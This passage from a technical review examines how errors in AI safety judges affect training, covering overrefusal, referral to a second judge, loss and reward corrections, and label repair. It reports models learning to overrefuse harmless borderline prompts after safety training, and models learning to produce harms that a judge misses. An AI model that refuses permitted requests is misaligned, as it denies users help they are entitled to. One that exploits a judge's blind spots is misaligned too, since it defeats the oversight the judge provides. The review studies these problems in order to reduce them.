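| WildGuard probability | 4.0%, 6.3% | 59.1%, 19.6% | 40.3%, 45.2% |
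| **Qwen, before training** | 24.0% | 17.9% | – |
| Probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Probability, with helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |
| Probability, with referral | 6.0%, 23.7% | 74.3%, 17.7% | 13.3%, 20.0% |

The probability reward made both models much safer, but its effect on overrefusal depended on the model. Llama refused fewer OR-Bench-Hard prompts than before, while Qwen's refusals rose from 17.9% to 47.8% in one run and 76.9% in the other. On the easier XSTest prompts, the same two Qwen runs refused 10.0% and 20.8%, up from 8.4%, so a developer who used only that test would have seen much less of the problem.

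Wrong harm verdicts on answers to harmless prompts can't have caused this increase, because in these runs the harm verdict affected the reward only on prompts labelled harmful. The model lost reward for refusing the rest. The refusals probably spread from the harmful prompts, as they did in the fine-tuning experiments by Lu, Xue and their colleagues. Other errors may have contributed, since some prompts may have been mislabelled and Jev's verdicts on refusals were imperfect.

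The two studies show that a model can learn to overrefuse without false alarms from the judge, and that including harmless prompts doesn't always prevent it. Qwen3-4B, trained only on harmful prompts with no reward for helping, refused nearly everything. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, 60% of the prompts rewarded the model for not refusing. This prevented near-total refusal, but one Qwen run still refused three-quarters of the borderline test prompts. Kim and Kumar likewise note that using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason about safety has only partly reduced overrefusal.

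A model can also answer a prompt without being helpful. After training with the probability reward, Llama's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 183 and 283 tokens in the two runs, down from 444, and were mostly judged worse than the original model's. Adding the helpfulness score reversed this on Llama and recovered most of the loss on Qwen, but did not reliably lower refusals of borderline prompts.

The Qwen Team's hybrid reward seems to have done better, with 5.3% refusals. It also penalised refusals of harmful prompts, which is where the habit of refusing starts. The comparison is loose, though, because the Qwen Team did not test on OR-Bench-Hard and used a different model and training algorithm.

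Two runs per setting are also too few for small differences to mean much. With the helpfulness score, the two Qwen runs, which differed only in random seed, ended at 70.2% and 26.6% refusals. Results also varied within runs. One Llama run with the probability reward had an attack success rate of 1.3% at step 200 and 15.3% at step 300. Both models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and training updated only a small set of added weights, so larger models or full training could behave differently.

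### Referring uncertain cases to a second judge

A cheap judge that reports its confidence could decide the easy cases and refer the rest to a stronger judge. This works well for evaluation. Li and colleagues used Jev's verdict when it was confident and referred the other 31% of 1,610 comparisons to GPT-6. The pair was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. Jev's confidence was less useful when the worse answer was written more elaborately.

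Referral can't correct a confident mistake, because the second judge never sees it. Sending every case to the second judge might not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had language models grade the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong. The models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Those cases involved grading answers against rubrics rather than judging safety, but the audit of Jev's safety verdicts suggests a similar pattern.

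Referral did not clearly improve safety when Lee and colleagues used it in the training reward. They sent the responses that Jev was unsure about to GPT-4o mini and used its yes/no verdict as the reward. In the audit sample, GPT-4o mini caught seven of the nine harmful responses in this uncertain group but also flagged 18 of the 31 harmless ones. On Llama, attack success was about the same as without referral, while refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 25.6% to 49.7% in one run and from 15.7% to 39.3% in the other. This is the strongest evidence in either study that false alarms cause overrefusal, but it isn't conclusive, because referral also changed part of the reward from a probability to a yes/no verdict, and on Qwen, refusals rose in one run and fell in the other.

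A stronger second judge would probably do less damage. GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of the same nine harmful responses and flagged only eight of the 31 harmless ones, but the researchers did not use it in training.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports the one clearly positive result for referral during training. A reward model compared pairs of responses, and the comparisons it was unsure about went to a strong reasoning model. This produced better trained models than referring the same number of comparisons at random. The measure of uncertainty rises when a comparison is unlike anything in the reward model's training data. It deliberately leaves out close calls, because people disagree about those and a stronger judge can't settle them. Jev's single probability does not separate these two kinds of uncertainty, and many of its uncertain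 safety verdicts may be close calls. Lee and colleagues did not reproduce this method, because it compares pairs and Jev scores each response separately in their setup. Their weaker results may therefore reflect their choice of second judge, or of cases to send it, more than the idea of referral.

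## Correcting the training loss for known error rates

A developer who knows *m* and *f* can keep every verdict and change how much each one counts in training, rather than changing some verdicts by referring uncertain cases to a second judge. If the errors are random, training on the judge's labels then has the same average effect as training on correct ones, even though nobody knows which labels are wrong.

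### The unbiased loss

The method is easiest to follow for a classifier, such as a new guard model that learns from an older judge's verdicts. For one item, let ℓ_safe be the classifier's loss if the right label is "safe", and ℓ_harm its loss if the right label is "harmful". The developer sees only whether the judge passed or flagged the item, and so needs two corrected losses, *L*_pass and *L*_flag. Over the judge's random errors, these should average to ℓ_safe for a safe item and to ℓ_harm for a harmful one:

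$$(1-f)\,L_{\text{pass}} + f\,L_{\text{flag}} = \ell_{\text{safe}}, \qquad m\,L_{\text{pass}} + (1-m)\,L_{\text{flag}} = \ell_{\text{harm}}$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$L_{\text{pass}} = \frac{(1-m)\,\ell_{\text{safe}} - f\,\ell_{\text{harm}}}{J}, \qquad L_{\text{flag}} = \frac{(1-f)\,\ell_{\text{harm}} - m\,\ell_{\text{safe}}}{J}$$

Natarajan and colleagues published this correction in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues adapt it to reinforcement learning in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026). They credit the 2013 paper with showing that a loss on noisy labels can be turned into an unbiased estimate of the loss on clean labels if the error rates are known.

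In the running example *J* is 0.84, so an item that the judge passes counts 1.06 times its loss as safe minus 0.06 times its loss as harmful. A flagged item counts 1.13 times its loss as harmful minus 0.13 times its loss as safe. A safe item passes 95% of the time, so its average corrected loss is

$$0.95\,(1.0595\,\ell_{\text{safe}} - 0.0595\,\ell_{\text{harm}}) + 0.05\,(1.1310\,\ell_{\text{harm}} - 0.1310\,\ell_{\text{safe}}) = \ell_{\text{safe}}$$

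The two ℓ_harm terms are −0.0565 and +0.0565, so they cancel. The same happens to the ℓ_safe terms for a harmful item.

The price is variance. For a safe item, the corrected loss takes one of two values depending on the verdict, and these values differ by (ℓ_safe − ℓ_harm)/*J*. Its variance is therefore

$$\frac{f(1-f)}{J^2}\,(\ell_{\text{safe}} - \ell_{\text{harm}})^2$$

For the judge in the running example, the standard deviation of a safe item's corrected loss is 0.26 times the gap between the item's two losses. Llama 3.1 8B, which flagged 84.8% of safe items in Hu's tests, has a *J* of 0.075. The corrected loss for an item it passed would be 12.3 times the item's loss as safe minus 11.3 times its loss as harmful, and the standard deviation for a safe item would be 4.8 times the gap. A developer using Llama 3.1 8B would need about 340 times as many safe items as one using the first judge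 to average out the noise to the same level.

The minus signs can also cause overfitting. With the usual logarithmic loss, ℓ_harm grows without limit as the classifier becomes certain that an item is safe. The corrected loss of a passed item subtracts a multiple of ℓ_harm, so it can fall without limit, and a large model can keep lowering it by memorising every verdict, including the wrong ones.

Patrini and colleagues applied loss correction to neural networks in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2017), which sets this "backward" correction beside a "forward" one that avoids the minus signs. The forward correction adjusts the classifier's predictions instead of its losses. If the classifier gives an item a probability *q* of being safe, the judge should pass it with probability

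$$(1-f)\,q + m\,(1-q) = m + Jq$$

Training then fits this number to the judge's verdicts. In the running example, a classifier that gives an item a 100% chance of being safe predicts a 95% chance of a pass. If the judge flags the item anyway, the loss is −log 0.05, or about 3, whereas the ordinary loss would be infinite. With enough data and the right rates, the best fit is the true *q*. A low *J* still makes *q* harder to estimate, because *q* then has little effect on the predicted verdict.

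### Keeping the responses that a filter rejects

Supervised fine-tuning needs a different version of the correction, because the developer wants the model to imitate safe responses and ignore harmful ones. An ignored response has a loss of zero, so ℓ_harm is 0. The formulas then give each passed response a weight of (1 − *m*)/*J*, or 1.06, and each flagged response a weight of −*m*/*J*, or −0.13.

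An ordinary filter makes this correction impossible because it deletes the flagged responses. The remaining responses all have the same verdict and the same weight, so multiplying their losses by 1.06 leaves contamination at 1.27%. To use the correction, a developer has to keep the flagged responses.

Averages show why the rejected pile is useful. Let *K* be the model's average loss on the kept pile, which is 1.27% harmful, and *R* its average loss on the rejected pile, which is 66.4% harmful. If the errors are random, the safe responses in both piles have the same average loss, *S*, and so do the harmful ones, *H*:

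$$K = 0.9873\,S + 0.0127\,H, \qquad R = 0.3358\,S + 0.6642\,H$$

Eliminating *H* gives the average loss on clean, safe responses:

$$S = 1.0195\,K - 0.0195\,R$$

This is the same correction as before. The kept pile has 8,660 responses, each with a weight of 1.06, and the rejected pile has 1,340, each with a weight of −0.13. Dividing each pile's total weight by the 9,000 safe responses gives 1.0195 and −0.0195. If the true averages are 2 for safe responses and 3 for harmful ones, *K* is 2.013 and *R* is 2.664, and the formula gives exactly 2.

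The formula is safest when used only for measurement, such as measuring how well a model predicts clean, safe text. As a training objective, it moves the model towards the kept responses and slightly away from the rejected ones. A language model's loss on a rejected response has no upper limit, so training could keep lowering the total loss by making rejected responses ever less likely, even though a third of them are safe. A developer would need to cap that part of the loss. None of the studies cited in this section trains a language model this way.

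#### Wrong rates and systematic errors

Suppose the developer uses an estimate, *m̂*, in place of the true miss rate. Each harmful response then keeps an average weight of

$$\frac{m - \hat m}{1 - \hat m - f}$$

when it should have none. The audit of 1,134 responses put *m* between about 6% and 18%. At 6%, the 1,000 harmful responses in the running example keep a total weight of 56, about half of the 110 that an ordinary filter leaves. At 18%, their total weight is −91, so training pushes the model away from harmful text. An error in *f* matters much less here, since it only rescales the weight on the safe responses.

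Systematic errors can make the corrected data worse than the filtered data, even when the overall false-alarm and miss rates are exactly right. In this table, 400 of the 450 false alarms are answers about drug doses, and all 110 misses are stories.

| Group | Correct total weight | After ordinary filtering | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 safe answers about doses | 500 | 100 | 54 |
| 8,500 other safe responses | 8,500 | 8,450 | 8,946 |
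| 110 harmful stories | 0 | 110 | 117 |
| 890 other harmful responses | 0 | 0 | −117 |

The safe responses add up to 9,000 and the harmful ones to 0, exactly as they should. But the correction nearly halves the weight of the dose answers left after filtering and slightly increases the weight on the harmful stories.

Using separate rates for each topic would fix this in principle. If *f* is 80% and *m* is 11% on questions about doses, *J* is 0.09 there, and the formulas give a passed answer a weight of 9.9 and a flagged one −1.2. The weights of the safe dose answers then add up to 500 again. But the 100 safe answers that passed each count almost ten times, so the model may learn their individual quirks. Even separate rates don't help with the stories, because if the judge passes every story, safe or harmful, *J* is zero and the formulas divide by zero.

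### Preference pairs with reversed labels

In preference data, the equivalent error is a pair with the worse response marked as preferred. Let ε be the share of such pairs, and let ℒ(*w*, *l*) be the ordinary DPO loss when the label says that *w* beats *l*. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two corrections. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes in some of the loss for the opposite label:

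$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conservative}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)$$

Their own method, robust DPO, subtracts it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The robust DPO loss is the unbiased loss with *m* and *f* both equal to ε. At a 10% flip rate, robust DPO weights the loss for the recorded preference by 1.125 and the loss for the reversed preference by −0.125, while conservative DPO uses weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

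Suppose the model already scores the better response 2 points above the worse one. The table shows how strongly each method pushes the model towards the label on a correct pair and on a reversed one. It also shows the average push towards the better response when 10% of pairs are reversed.

| Method | Correct pair | Reversed pair | Average push towards the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.119 | – | 0.119 |
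| DPO | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.019 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.019 | 0.781 | −0.061 |
| Robust DPO | 0.244 | 1.006 | 0.119 |

Robust DPO strengthens the update from every pair, including those with reversed labels, to restore the training signal that clean labels would give. This relies on correct pairs outnumbering reversed ones. Conservative DPO limits how confident the model becomes, which may prevent overfitting but doesn't remove the bias from label errors.

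Chowdhury and colleagues prove that robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%. Overestimating the flip rate is riskier than underestimating it. If the true rate is 10% and the developer assumes 20%, the average push to widen the gap between the two scores never falls below 0.17, however large the gap gets, so training keeps widening it. If the true rate is 20% and the developer assumes 10%, the gap stops growing at about 1.9 points.

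#### Mixed results with random flips

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels reversed. Robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. On the noisy labels, ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO reached 0.83.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, found no such advantage. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, reversed 20–40% of the preference pairs and gave robust DPO the true reversal rate. Robust DPO stayed within half a percentage point of ordinary DPO at every noise level, and with 40% of pairs reversed it scored 79.7% against ordinary DPO's 79.6%.

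The short training may explain this. Until the model learns to distinguish the two responses in a pair, every pair has the same weight in the update, and robust DPO only multiplies that weight by 1/(1 − 2ε). Common optimisers such as Adam adjust the step size, which largely cancels a constant multiplier. The correction changes the direction of training only after the model has developed strong preferences.

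Nishimori and colleagues propose a method that needs no estimate of ε. It replaces the logarithmic loss with a symmetric one, whose values for a label and its opposite add up to a constant. Random flips then shrink the differences between models' average losses without changing which model has the lowest. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^*d*), where *d* is the model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one. When the model scores the better response 2 points higher, the gradient with respect to *d* is the same size (0.105) whether the label is correct or reversed. Under DPO, the gradient is about seven times as large for the reversed label as for the correct one. With 40% flips, the sigmoid loss won 82.1% of comparisons. A symmetric loss recovers the ranking of responses but not how much better one is than another.

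#### Unequal flip rates

Labels may be wrong more often in one direction, such as when an annotator favours whichever response came from a famous model. Nishimori and colleagues prove that this adds no difficulty as long as the error rate in each direction is fixed. The order of the two responses in a dataset is arbitrary, and swapping them swaps the label, so two unequal rates have the same effect as their weighted average. For example, if the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and labels are never wrong for those pairs but wrong half the time for the rest, the effective flip rate is 10%.

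With a safety judge, pairs of two safe responses may be a bigger problem than reversed pairs. Suppose the judge labels each response separately and the developer keeps the pairs in which it passes one and flags the other. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses and misses 11% of harmful ones, it reverses a pair of one safe and one harmful response only 0.05 × 0.11 = 0.55% of the time. But it flags exactly one of two safe responses 9.5% of the time. If 10% of responses are harmful and the responses in a pair are independent, about a third of the kept pairs compare two safe responses. Random false alarms in these pairs mostly add noise. However, if the judge flags straight answers and never refusals, every kept pair of a safe answer and a refusal favours the refusal, and correcting for a small flip rate barely changes that.

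#### When some pairs are more likely to be wrong

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip rate, ε_x. A small logistic model predicts it from the responses' lengths, how surprising the language model finds them, and how far apart it scores them. The loss is a forward correction:

$$-\log\left[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)\right]$$

Here *p* is the trained model's probability that the labelled winner really is better. When ε_x exceeds one half, training follows the opposite of the label. After a warm-up period, training alternates between the two models.

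For the main experiment, the researchers tied the flips to features of the text and trained Pythia-1B, a small language model. They then measured how often it scored the better response higher on clean test pairs:

| Method | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips | HH_Golden, no added flips | HH_Golden, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 51.9% | 98.9% | 58.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2% | 53.9% | 99.2% | 60.9% |
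| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 47.7% | 96.8% | 56.8% |
| Separate rate for each pair | 73.1% | 70.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

At 40% flips, robust DPO did slightly worse than no correction on both datasets. (A language model's comparison of the written responses was less one-sided: on HH_Golden, it preferred robust DPO's responses to the starting model's 54% of the time, compared with 27% for DPO's.)

The near-perfect recovery on HH_Golden is partly due to how the test was designed. Xu and colleagues generated the flips with the same kind of logistic model that they used to predict them, and flipped every pair above a threshold, so the flips followed a clean pattern. They made the task harder by letting the predictor see only the length features. A safety judge's errors may depend on features that nobody thought to give the predictor, such as dialect or writing style. The convergence proof also assumes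 that the language model already predicts the true preferences, which noisy labels make difficult.

#### Reliability-weighted DPO

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, published in October 2026, drop the features and use the model's own disagreement with each label. Every pair gets a reliability weight, *w*, between 0 and 1, and the probability of the observed label becomes

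$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the pair irrelevant and 0 reverses its label. The method first trains with DPO, then alternates between updating the weights and updating the model. A penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 for pairs whose labels the model agrees with or contradicts only mildly. In the language-model experiments, a pair whose label the model contradicts by two standard deviations gets a weight of 0.66 after the first update.

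The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, some with randomly flipped labels. A reward model then compared the fine-tuned model's responses with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means the two are equally good. PLC-DPO is a rival method that mixes each label with its opposite.

| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
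|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The new method held up much better than a correction with one global rate, but no better than PLC-DPO. The new method and PLC-DPO also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers added no flips (52.8% and 53.8%), so part of their advantage doesn't come from undoing the flips. The original labels may already contain errors, or softer training may suit this data.

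The weights did not identify flipped pairs very well. They fell below 1 for only 30–31% of flipped pairs, and for 11–13% of correct ones. Having only one label per pair limits what any method can learn. Luo and colleagues show that even someone who knew the true preference gap *d*, and had no other clue whether the label was flipped, would guess wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|*d*|), which is 12% at a gap of 2.

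Systematic flips were also hard to correct. In simulations where the flips depended on a feature of the data, the relative error was 0.526 with the new method, 0.556 with robust DPO and 0.666 with DPO, compared with 0.167 for correct labels. The new method starts from the DPO model's preferences, so if systematic errors have already made those preferences wrong, it will give more weight to the wrong labels. The theory requires a starting model that points in roughly the right direction, and Luo and colleagues note that flips tied to a feature can violate this condition.

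#### Preference corrections on safety data

Three of these studies used safety-related data. Chowdhury and colleagues also tested on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless preferences. With the flip rate set to 10%, robust DPO improved Llama 2 7B's win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. Nishimori and colleagues used the same source, and Xu and colleagues used HH_Golden, another Anthropic preference set.

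These results provide little evidence about safety judges. The researchers measured win rates or agreement with the preferred response, and Nishimori and colleagues told their evaluator to compare helpfulness. In Kumar and colleagues' audit of HH-RLHF, a judge rated both responses safe in 85% of the pairs, so a model can recover most of those preferences without learning anything about harm. The researchers also added label errors at random or by a simple formula, and a real judge's errors may follow patterns that are much harder to correct for. Developers would need to test how the corrections affect attack success and overrefusal.

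### Corrected rewards

The unbiased correction carries over to reinforcement learning with no new algebra. If *r* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a flag, the corrected reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{r - m}{J}$$

In the running example, the reward is 1.06 for a pass and −0.13 for a flag, the same values as the weights in fine-tuning. The reward averages exactly 1 for safe responses and 0 for harmful ones.

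In GRPO, this correction alone has no effect, because normalising the rewards within each group cancels both the subtraction of *m* and the division by *J*.

Hou uses this property to argue that GRPO needs no correction. Random flips shrink and shift the expected reward relative to the true one. GRPO's normalisation removes both effects, and Adam removes any remaining constant scaling. This leaves only extra variance, which should grow with the noise. Hou's experiments roughly fit this prediction. After 60 steps, a run with 10% flips had kept 99% of the normal gain, while two runs with 30% flips had kept 61% and 83%.

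That argument holds for a constant rescaling, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, σ̃, and not by that of the true ones, σ. El Mansouri and colleagues show that noise therefore multiplies the reward part of each prompt's update by

$$J\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

For the judge in the running example, this factor is 0.84 for a prompt with a 50% harm rate, 0.74 at 10% and 0.36 at 1%. Prompts that rarely produce harm therefore lose most of their influence. Adam can't restore the balance between prompts because it rescales them all together, and it can't undo the weakening of the reward relative to a KL penalty.

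#### Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues correct the reward and replace the standard deviation. They estimate the true variance by taking the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part that the judge's errors would produce. They also test a simpler variant, Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

For the realistic tests, the researchers used reward models to mark answers to school maths problems. One of these models, AceMath-7B-RM, had a miss rate of 2.0% and a false-alarm rate of 39.2% on their calibration set.

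| Trained model and algorithm | Reward model | No correction | Reward correction only | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Dr. GRPO | AceMath | 52.5% | – | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Dr. GRPO | Llama 3.1 8B | 64.0% | – | 68.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, Dr. GRPO | AceMath | 70.9% | – | 73.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, GRPO | AceMath | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, GRPO | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |

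The largest gain is 6.7 points. On coding problems, the full correction added 1.5 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama.

The results for the reward correction alone cast doubt on the smaller gains. The paper proves that this correction can't change GRPO's advantages, so those runs should match the uncorrected ones, but one scored 3.7 points lower and the other 0.8 points higher. El Mansouri and colleagues read the drop as confirmation that both parts of the correction are necessary. But if the code follows the formulas, differences of up to 3.7 points can arise by chance, and the full correction improved the GRPO runs by only 2.6 and 2.8 points.

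The 6.7-point gain may come from strengthening the reward relative to the KL penalty, without repairing individual errors. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group average removes the shift, so the correction only divides every advantage by *J*. With AceMath, *J* is 0.588, which makes the advantages 1.7 times as large. A developer could get the same ratio of reward to penalty by cutting the KL penalty to 59% of its usual strength. A run with that weaker penalty and no correction would show whether anything else contributed to the gain.

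Artificial noise gave similarly uneven results. With a 10% miss rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, the correction raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 59.8% to 71.0%, above the 65.7% the model reached with error-free rewards. Removing noise alone should not beat error-free rewards by 5 points. On harder problems, with a 30% miss rate and a 40% false-alarm rate, the correction raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 24.9% to 31.6%, still far below the 52.2% the model reached with error-free rewards.

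Estimating the true variance would be difficult in safety training, where harmful responses are often rare. The judge in the running example wrongly flags an average of 1.6 out of every 32 safe responses. If it flags only one response in a group of 32, the variation expected from its errors alone is greater than the variation in the group, so the estimated true variance is negative. The algorithm replaces negative estimates with a small positive number. Dividing by the square root of that number could give the flagged response, which is probably a false alarm, a very large penalty.

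#### Forward correction from the false-alarm rate

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a backward correction like the one above and a forward one that needs only the false-alarm rate. A simple set of weights shows how one rate can be enough. Give each pass a weight of *f* and each flag a weight of −(1 − *f*). In the running example, these are 0.05 and −0.95. Safe responses then average

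$$0.95 \times 0.05 - 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0$$

and harmful ones average −0.84, which is −*J*. The miss rate affects only the size of the penalty on harmful responses. This is useful in safety work because misses are scarce and *m* is hard to estimate.

These weights are again the original reward minus a constant, so GRPO's normalisation would cancel them too. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues avoid this by applying both corrections after the normalisation. When false alarms depended on an answer's format, training with the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without it. With real checkers, the two corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the reward from a rule-based checker. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-alarm rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers (about 10%, according to Gupta and Joshi). According to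 Cai and colleagues' abstract, the forward correction learns faster and stays stable under heavier noise.

#### Errors that a corrected reward cannot remove

These reward experiments used mathematics and code, where a trusted answer or a set of tests shows whether a correction worked. They also mostly avoided the most damaging errors. Gupta and Joshi note that neither Cai and colleagues nor El Mansouri and colleagues tested their corrections on misses that the trained model can learn to produce. Zhu and Kang used the model's own earlier mistakes as the wrong reference answers, and the forward correction failed even when it was given the true error rates.

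A formula that uses only the verdict can't distinguish between two responses with the same verdict. If the judge passes a harmful story and a helpful answer to the same prompt, both get 1.06 instead of 1, so the correction doesn't reduce the model's incentive to write the story. Distinguishing them requires information beyond the verdict, such as an audit that measures the judge's miss rate on stories.

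The rates also go out of date as the model changes. El Mansouri and colleagues measured theirs before training, on a set of correct answers, half of which they had altered to make them wrong, so the wrong answers did not come from the trained model. Suppose a safety judge's miss rate rises from 11% to 50% because the model now writes more of the harm that the judge overlooks. A correction that still assumes 11% then gives harmful responses an average reward of 0.46 instead of 0.

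## Repairing labels, setting the threshold and using human review

Loss corrections account for wrong labels without identifying them. A developer can also look for labels that are probably wrong and change them, adjust the judge's threshold for flagging a response, and choose which responses people should review.

### Confident learning

Confident learning looks for label errors by comparing each label with the prediction of a classifier that never trained on it. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the method, which works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. On the running example's 10,000 responses, it would go like this:

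1. Split the responses into four parts. Train a classifier on the judge's labels for three parts, predict the labels of the fourth, and rotate until every response has a prediction. (A classifier can memorise the wrong labels it trains on, so its predictions for those responses would hide the errors.)
2. Set a threshold for each label. For "safe", it is the average predicted probability of "safe" among the responses the judge passed. For "harmful", it is the average predicted probability of "harmful" among those it flagged. Suppose these are 0.94 and 0.61.
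3. Count a response as confidently safe or confidently harmful if its predicted probability reaches that threshold. Leave out responses that reach neither.
4. Scale up the counts so that they add up to the number of responses the judge passed and the number it flagged.
5. List the responses whose confident class contradicts the judge's label, with the strongest contradictions first.

| Judge's label | Confidently safe | Confidently harmful | Neither | Scaled up |
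|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed (8,660)** | 6,840 | 88 | 1,732 | 8,550 safe, 110 harmful |
| **Flagged (1,340)** | 360 | 712 | 268 | 450 safe, 890 harmful |

The list of suspects has 88 possible misses and 360 possible false alarms. The scaled counts also give a miss rate of 11% and a false-alarm rate of 5% without any human labels. The counts in this example are invented and recover the true rates exactly, but real counts rarely will. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error if the errors are random and the classifier's predictions are close enough to ideal.

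The method fails when the judge's errors are systematic. If the judge passes every harmful story, the classifier learns that stories are safe and lists none of them as suspected misses. The problem is worse for drug doses, where the method marks correct labels as errors. The judge flagged 400 of the 500 safe answers about doses, so a classifier that has learned this pattern gives the other 100 a probability of about 0.8 of being harmful. Because this is above the threshold of 0.61, the 100 correct passes become suspected misses. A developer who relabelled suspects automatically would delete the last safe answers on the topic.

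Even without this problem, a suspect may be labelled correctly. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the method's suspects in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, did not match the errors that people recognised. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, deleted the suspects from three Russian text datasets and retrained a classifier on the rest. On the smallest dataset, deleting 35% of the examples raised the F1 score from 0.644 to 0.658. On the largest, deleting 4% made almost no difference. On the third, deleting 18% lowered the score from 0.664 to 0.626, and 82% of the deleted examples came from the rarer class. Some of these probably had correct labels but were hard to classify. Harm is the rarer class in most safety data, so it is safer to have people check the suspects than to delete them.

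### An audit of 11 harmlessness datasets

Paying people to check every label is expensive. Jigsaw, which built a dataset of about two million online comments, paid 1.5 cents per judgment. At that price, ten judgments per comment on each of seven kinds of toxicity would cost about two million dollars. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (2023), Zhu, Wang and colleagues therefore looked for label errors automatically in 11 datasets. Seven came from Jigsaw's comments, one for each kind of toxicity, and the others came from BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and two Anthropic collections.

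Their method trains no classifier. It turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the texts closest to it, on the assumption that close neighbours have the same true label. If the errors are also independent, the chance that *k* neighbouring texts all have the label "harmful" is

$$r_k = h(1-m)^k + (1-h)f^k$$

In the running example, this is 13.4% for one text, 8.1% for two and 7.1% for three. These three measurements are enough to solve for the three unknowns *h*, *m* and *f*, provided the labels are better than chance. The method then ranks the texts by how much their neighbours disagree with their labels, and changes as many labels as the estimated error rates imply.

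The method changed an average of 6.16% of the labels. People did not verify most of these changes, so the figure is an estimate of the error rate. Two datasets raise the average for reasons that have little to do with careless annotators. Zhu and colleagues split each preference pair in Anthropic's harmlessness data (15.1% changed) and labelled the preferred conversation harmless, even though both could be harmful. When they kept the pairs whole, the method flagged only 5.4% of them as suspect. They also split long conversations in Anthropic's red-team data (12.4% changed) into single exchanges and gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation. The other nine datasets average 4.5%.

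Zhu and colleagues then trained classifiers on the original and the repaired labels. This table shows the accuracy of BERT, a small language model, on the four conversation datasets. The "own" columns show each classifier's accuracy on the same kind of labels it was trained on, and the "agreed" columns show its accuracy on only the test items whose labels the repair method did not change.

| Dataset | Own: original | Own: repaired | Agreed: original | Agreed: repaired |
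|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 88.4% | 92.1% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.0% | 91.4% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| Anthropic red-team | 79.3% | 82.1% | 82.1% | 82.9% |
| Anthropic harmless | 49.7% | 68.8% | 48.0% | 63.2% |

The "own" columns overstate the gain from the repair, because the method also removed disagreements from the test labels, which made the test easier. On the agreed labels, the gain is about one point or less on three datasets. The gain is large only on the harmless data, where splitting the pairs had left labels no better than chance.

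A check with human labels was more encouraging. The researchers took 1,000 comments that the method had flagged as possibly mislabeled and 1,000 that it had not, and had people relabel the disputed ones. Training on repaired labels raised BERT's F1 score for toxicity from 47.3 to 53.9, and GPT-2's from 41.3 to 55.2. Flagged comments made up half of this test, far more than in the full dataset, so the gain on ordinary comments would be smaller. This is good evidence that repaired labels can produce a better judge, but the researchers did not test whether a chatbot trained on the repaired data becomes safer.

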